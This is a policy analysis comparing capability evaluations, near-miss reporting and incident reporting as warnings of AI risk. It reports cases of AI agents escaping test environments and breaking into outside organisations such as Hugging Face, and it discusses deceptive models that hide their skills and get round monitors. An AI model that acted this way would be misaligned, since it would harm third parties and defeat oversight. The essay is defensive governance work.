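The break-in at Hugging Face showed that hundreds of AI agents could coordinate an attack, an ability that no published test had measured. Evaluators can now write one, and the results may help the next investigator decide what to look for. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) calls for "mutually reinforcing" channels of this sort. But both kinds of report can fail at the same time, and neither helps if nobody responds.

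### What each kind of report adds

Incidents show how models behave outside evaluations. An evaluator can measure whether a model could help a criminal break into a company, but only an incident can show that a criminal has tried, which safeguard he got past, and whether the model did more than he asked.

One incident also gives other companies a reason to search their own records. After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic re-examined its recent hacking tests. It found three cases in which its models had reached the internet and entered outside organisations' systems without permission, according to Small Wars Journal (2026).

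Capability results help investigators know what to look for. If a new model can complete a 32-step attack on a company network, its developer knows to search customer logs for attempts at one, and network operators know which intrusions to expect. Officials should also use these results to assess small incidents, judging a near miss by what the next, more capable model could do with the same tendency. The model that sent real visa applications to the State Department did little damage, but a model that made the same mistake while connected to a power company's controls could do a great deal if it had the skill to operate them.

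The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* gives the main reason to collect capability reports even where incident reporting works well: people can use them to prevent the most serious incidents before the first one happens. But Wei and Heim point out that new abilities may appear only after release, so checks before release can't prevent every incident.

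### Which signal suits which failure

| Signal | If failure would be sudden | If failure would be gradual | If nobody knows which |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute reports | Useful. They can arrive before the model exists, though they don't identify the danger | Weak. People can hand over more decisions without any new training run | Worth keeping. They are cheap and show officials whom to ask |
| Progress measures | Useful. Faster progress shortens every other warning | Mostly weak. AI's share of AI research is the exception, because it records decisions passing from people to AI | Useful. Faster progress is a reason to prepare sooner in either case |
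| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Strong for misuse, weaker for a takeover by a model that hides its skills | Weak. A model gets the same score however heavily people rely on it | Essential. They can identify a specific danger before any harm |
| Near misses | Potentially strong. Failed attempts may come first even if harms don't | Fair. They include averted accidents but not the lawful transfer of decisions | Very useful. They can occur in either case |
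| Harms | None. By definition, no smaller harms of the same kind come first | Good if officials add them up, poor if they judge each one alone | Necessary, but a quiet year proves little |

Near misses are more valuable than most current laws imply, because a model might try to escape and fail before a sudden catastrophe. But a model skilled enough to avoid failed attempts would also leave no near misses, so their absence is only mildly reassuring.

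To detect gradual failure, officials have to count related harms together. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested ten incidents against eight criteria for deciding which ones need international attention. In one incident, the chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour at its peak. A single image might rank low on a severity scale, and the incident was flagged only because the criteria allowed related cases to count together. The criteria were written with near misses in mind, but they still excluded one, an alleged plot to use the poison ricin.

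Some harms occur continuously rather than as separate incidents. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's figure that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Because an alert for any such harm would be constant, they propose copying banks, which expect some fraud and investigate when losses exceed a set tolerance. If the ChatGPT figure usually stayed between 0.06% and 0.08%, for instance, a rise to 0.12% would trigger an investigation. This works only for harms that somebody counts. Officials would still need the measures of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues proposed to notice when courts or ministries lawfully hand decisions to AI.

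The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends a different response to each type of risk: rapid containment for frequent harms, long-term monitoring for slow ones, and tests with preset thresholds for irreversible ones. A government that doesn't know which type it faces needs all three. It can save money by continuously collecting cheap signals, such as compute notices and near misses, and paying for large studies when those signals change. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, also prefer several imperfect signals to a single definitive one.

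### When both systems miss the same danger

Suppose that capability reports miss 30% of dangers and incident reports miss 40%. The share that both miss depends on how often incident reports fail where capability reports have already failed:

share both miss = 0.30 × P(incident reports miss, given that capability reports missed)

| How the failures relate | Incident reports miss this share of what capability reports missed | Both miss |
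|---|---|---|
| Independent | 40% | 12% |
| Partly overlapping | 70% | 21% |
| Overlapping as much as possible | 100% | 30% |

In the last row, the second system catches nothing that the first missed. A less accurate second system could be more useful. If it missed 60% of dangers, but independently of the first, the two systems would both miss only 18%. Governments should therefore look for sources of information with different weaknesses, even if those sources are somewhat less accurate.

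The 12% figure can also mislead because it doesn't show which dangers are missed. Suppose 40% of dangers are sudden, and incident reports miss all of these but catch every other danger. If capability reports miss 30% of each kind, the two systems together still miss 12% of all dangers. But all the missed dangers are sudden, and they make up 30% of the sudden dangers.

Several problems can weaken both capability reports and incident reports. A deceptive model might hide its skills in tests and also avoid small accidents. A developer that monitors its agents badly may produce poor evidence for both kinds of report. Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies now decide how, when and what to report after AI breakouts. Because legal definitions also overlap, the state rules on capability reports and those on incident reports both exclude models trained with fewer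 than 10²⁶ operations.

Companies can also share a supplier. According to Small Wars Journal, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all worked with the same Israeli startup, which may have left a test environment connected to the internet by mistake. A model with internet access can look up answers, which distorts its score, and can attack outsiders while its developer believes it is isolated. The three companies' results would then be less independent than they looked.

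Capability reports and incident reports may both miss models outside the big companies. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes how University of Toronto researchers showed in June 2026 that publicly available models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. If a criminal released such a worm, no developer would be watching the model or have a duty to report what it did.

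Reports from victims can fill some of these gaps, because they don't depend on the developer noticing the incident. Hugging Face detected the July attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Aviation uses many sources for the same reason. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of aircraft collisions with wildlife are reported to the Federal Aviation Administration. Most reports come through one system, but at least ten others contribute.

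### Four proposals

In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) propose a clearinghouse for reports of AI abilities that people could use for attack or defence. They interviewed 66 experts and modelled the design on how security researchers report software flaws. Finders, such as company staff and outside testers, report the abilities they discover to a coordinator, preferably a US government office. The coordinator sorts the reports and passes them to defenders, such as federal agencies, AI companies and firms that make DNA to order, who act on them.

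In one hypothetical example, a company finds partway through training that its model can break into critical infrastructure. The coordinator tells the cybersecurity agency CISA, which confirms the result. The company tightens security, and federal agencies use the model to find flaws and get them fixed. When a hostile country builds a similar model a year later, its attacks achieve little. Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview partly resembled this example, in that partners used the model for defence.

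*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes that developers report both capabilities and incidents. Governments would receive plans for training runs, test results, and reports of incidents and near misses. Other developers and independent experts would receive the information about risks and safeguards, but not about how companies build their models. Developers would receive this information only if they contributed their own, which gives each a reason to join. The proposal doesn't settle when reports would be due.

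Zaheed Kara's brief for GovAI concentrates on incidents and near misses. It has seven recommendations:

1. Make developers report near misses.
2. Cover incidents during training, testing and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of serious cases.
4. Make it easier to trace an action to the agent responsible.
5. Specify which records developers must keep.
6. Try out legal protection for companies that report early and candidly.
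7. Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons.

Jen Easterly, who led CISA from 2021 to 2025, proposed in the Oman Observer that an AI risks council meet weekly. Technical leaders from AI companies would join intelligence and security officials to discuss incidents, near misses and new capabilities, including those of foreign models. They would consider the most dangerous plausible explanation for what they had seen and what to do if it was true. A classified assessment would go to one senior White House official with authority to order tests or start an emergency response. Easterly thinks this needs no new agency or law.

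For a rough comparison, OpenAI's agents first reached the internet on 26 May and broke into Hugging Face on 11 July.

| Proposal | What it could have delivered before the break-in | To whom | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| O’Brien and colleagues | Hacking scores for the unreleased model, if OpenAI had them | Federal coordinator, then a cybersecurity working group | After a test, by a deadline still to be set |
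| *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* | Training plans, test results and the May internet access | Government; risk information also to other developers and experts | Undecided |
| GovAI | The May internet access, as a near miss | Regulators, with lessons for other developers | By 29 May, if New York's 72-hour limit applied and OpenAI recognised the near miss at once |
| Oman Observer (Easterly) | Whatever OpenAI's representatives knew, alongside METR's public warning | One White House official | Within a week |

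Kara's rule would probably have helped most, because it could have given regulators about six weeks to ask why the agents were getting out. Easterly's council would have met about six times in that period, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the May messages, so OpenAI's representatives might not have known either. A legal duty to report would at least have given the team that saw the messages a reason to tell the company's leaders about them. For a dangerous model that had never misbehaved, O'Brien and colleagues' clearinghouse would be the better source of warning.

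A government could combine the proposals by sending near-miss reports and test results to one coordinator, which would brief one accountable official. The US government has started with incident reports. Hoefer reports that in October the White House's Super Intelligence Force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the disclosure process.

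### Would developers test less?

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* acknowledges that a duty to disclose safety tests could discourage rigorous testing. A company that expects an embarrassing result can avoid reporting it by not running the test. Arnold and Llerena see the same danger in laws that set no minimum standard for risk assessments.

The best remedy is to set a minimum list of tests and their dates in advance. A company would then have to report whether it ran them, and skipping one would be a violation. Arnold and Llerena also favour periodic reports because companies have less reason to rush an assessment when it isn't tied to a release. An outside auditor could check that a company had run the required tests and reported every result.

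Experience with data-breach laws suggests that mandatory reporting can improve behaviour, but that companies will use exemptions to avoid reporting. Wei and Heim cite a study by Kesari, who found that requiring companies to report breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there didn't report breaches even when thieves had taken the key. States that closed this loophole had 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches.

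Fear of punishment can also discourage reports of near misses. American aviation handles this by having NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, run a confidential reporting system. With some exceptions, the FAA can't use the reports to punish anyone. NASA has received more than two million reports since 1975. When the rail regulator copied the idea, only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would cooperate as airlines have, because the developers compete fiercely and guard technical details.

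The rail result is a good reason to make AI near-miss reports mandatory while protecting companies that report promptly. CNAS (2025) recommended that the US government prepare a plan for mandatory information sharing and testing in case voluntary arrangements fall short. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item from a software company, reports that the White House task force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents. Such protection should cover the report but not the conduct it describes, because otherwise a company could run a reckless test, report it promptly and face no consequences.

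### Leaks and rivals

A capability report could help attackers and competitors. An attacker who learns that a model can find a certain kind of flaw knows what to try with their own model, and a competitor may learn which training methods work. O'Brien and colleagues argue that defenders can act in time only if attackers are unaware of the ability or have no access to a model that has it.

The proposals differ on how much to put in writing. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* would give governments details of a model's design, data and training methods. The Federation of American Scientists would leave these details out of reports because thieves could use them to build a competing system. Its reports would cover the tests run, their results, safeguards, response plans and computing power. This shorter list is better for routine warnings. Officials can respond to a test result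 that shows dangerous hacking ability without knowing how the developer produced that ability, and an auditor who needs the training details can examine them at the company.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. Companies that share dangerous findings only with the government leave competitors to discover the same problem for themselves. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern, but the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (July 2025) found the details of how the agreement is implemented and used unclear. Arnold and Llerena also warn that information is of little use if it stays in a state agency with limited authority. They would let governments share selected reports with close allies and warn companies affected by a newly discovered flaw.

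A tiered system could handle most of this. The public would learn that a model had crossed a threshold, other developers would learn which kind of test revealed it, and only the relevant defenders would see the details. Some information would still leak. Even the news that a model can do something dangerous may encourage a rival to try, much as the bombing of Hiroshima showed other countries that an atomic bomb would work.

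### Too many alarms

O'Brien and colleagues estimate that their coordinator would need 15 staff and about $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. At 1,000 reports, each person would handle about 67 a year, or slightly more than one a week, at a cost of $8,000 per report. That is manageable for capability reports, most of which would come from five to ten companies.

Reports of near misses could overwhelm the same office. Wei and Heim cite a healthcare estimate that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harmful events. If the ratio were the same for AI, ten harmful incidents a year could come with 3,000 near misses, and each employee would have 200 more reports to read. People who receive that many alarms, nearly all about harmless events, soon learn to ignore them.

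Officials need a quick way to sort reports. O'Brien and colleagues suggest adapting the system CISA uses for software flaws, which labels each one with a category such as "Track", "Attend" or "Act". For AI, an official might track a modest rise in a model's hacking score, attend to a model that gets around its monitors, and act when a model shows both. Reports signed electronically by known testers could go to the front of the queue.

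One risk of sorting is a "frog-in-boiling-water" crisis, in which no single rise in ability is large enough to prompt a response. O'Brien and colleagues report that several experts worried about this. The Federation of American Scientists would start with a simple "fire alarm" for large jumps and add continuous monitoring as evidence of danger grew. That order made sense in 2024, when the Federation saw no immediate concern, but OpenAI's agents have since attacked a real company, so continuous monitoring should start now.

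### Whether anyone can respond

Premise 5 of the argument for capability reports is that people who receive a warning can act on it. O'Brien and colleagues list many ways to do so, including restricting access to a model, pausing its development, protecting its weights from theft, repairing infrastructure and improving the checks on DNA orders. In 2024, though, they found that responsibility for acting was unclear. Health and cybersecurity agencies could take charge of biological and hacking risks, but no one was obviously responsible for deception and loss of control.

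The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework in which a federal centre must evaluate models before release. The centre couldn't block a release. If it were also understaffed, it could miss its evaluation deadlines, and developers could then go ahead without an evaluation, which would make the requirement nearly meaningless. The World Internet Conference found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had fairly stable systems for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

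The US government can act forcefully, as its export controls on Anthropic's models showed in June, but planning ahead is better than improvising a ban. For example, a government could agree in advance that if a model completes the 32-step attack in more than half of its attempts, the developer will restrict access that day, CISA will check the result within a week, and power and water companies will get early help with repairs. Officials and companies could then rehearse the steps. They would already have argued over which scores are alarming enough, before anyone had a product to protect.

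Sarma and colleagues suggest similar triggers for revising a government's assumptions, including AI having substantially automated more than 50% of AI research. Claude led an estimated 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August 2026, and at the recent pace that share would pass 50% around February 2027. "Led" may not mean the same as "substantially automated", and the estimate covers only one company. Still, a government that reviewed the figure every August would learn that it had passed 50% about six months late. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments will be too slow if progress is this fast.

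Premise 5 therefore holds for some misuse risks, where agencies and companies already know what to protect. It is much weaker for loss of control. An official could receive an accurate warning about a deceptive model and have no agency to send it to, no agreed response and no legal power to stop the developer from using the model internally.

### Harms first or capabilities first?

The strongest argument for putting harms first is that they have already happened, while a capability score is a prediction that can be wrong. No published score indicated the scale of the Hugging Face attack, but smaller events came before it. If developers have to report such events, there should be many of these warnings. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience lists identifying early signs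 of larger harms as one purpose of incident reporting.

AI is also hurting people now. The World Internet Conference cites an OECD count of about 4,600 AI incidents and hazards reported in the media in 2025, and even more in the first eight months of 2026. The count partly reflects how much journalists write about AI, but people are being defrauded whether or not a catastrophe ever comes. Helping victims would give agencies practice in investigating AI, and victims can report harm without a developer's permission. If a catastrophe builds up gradually, or if a sudden one follows failed attempts, a government that studied harms and near misses well would have much of the warning it needed.

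The argument for putting capabilities first is that concentrating on harms could be a much worse mistake. If a government concentrates on capabilities and every danger turns out to have small precursors, it will have spent some money, delayed some models and perhaps neglected some victims. If it concentrates on harms and the first incident of some kind is a pandemic, millions of people could die before there is anything to report. Capability reports would be worth having for such dangers even if they missed 30% of them, because an incident database would miss them all.

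Capability reports are also practical to collect, since a handful of companies build most of the leading models and already test them. The warning time they provide is hard to make up later, because repairing power grids or preparing vaccines can take months. An agency that starts testing models for pandemic-related skills a year late may be unable to prevent the first attack, whereas it could still reduce AI fraud after a year's delay in counting cases.
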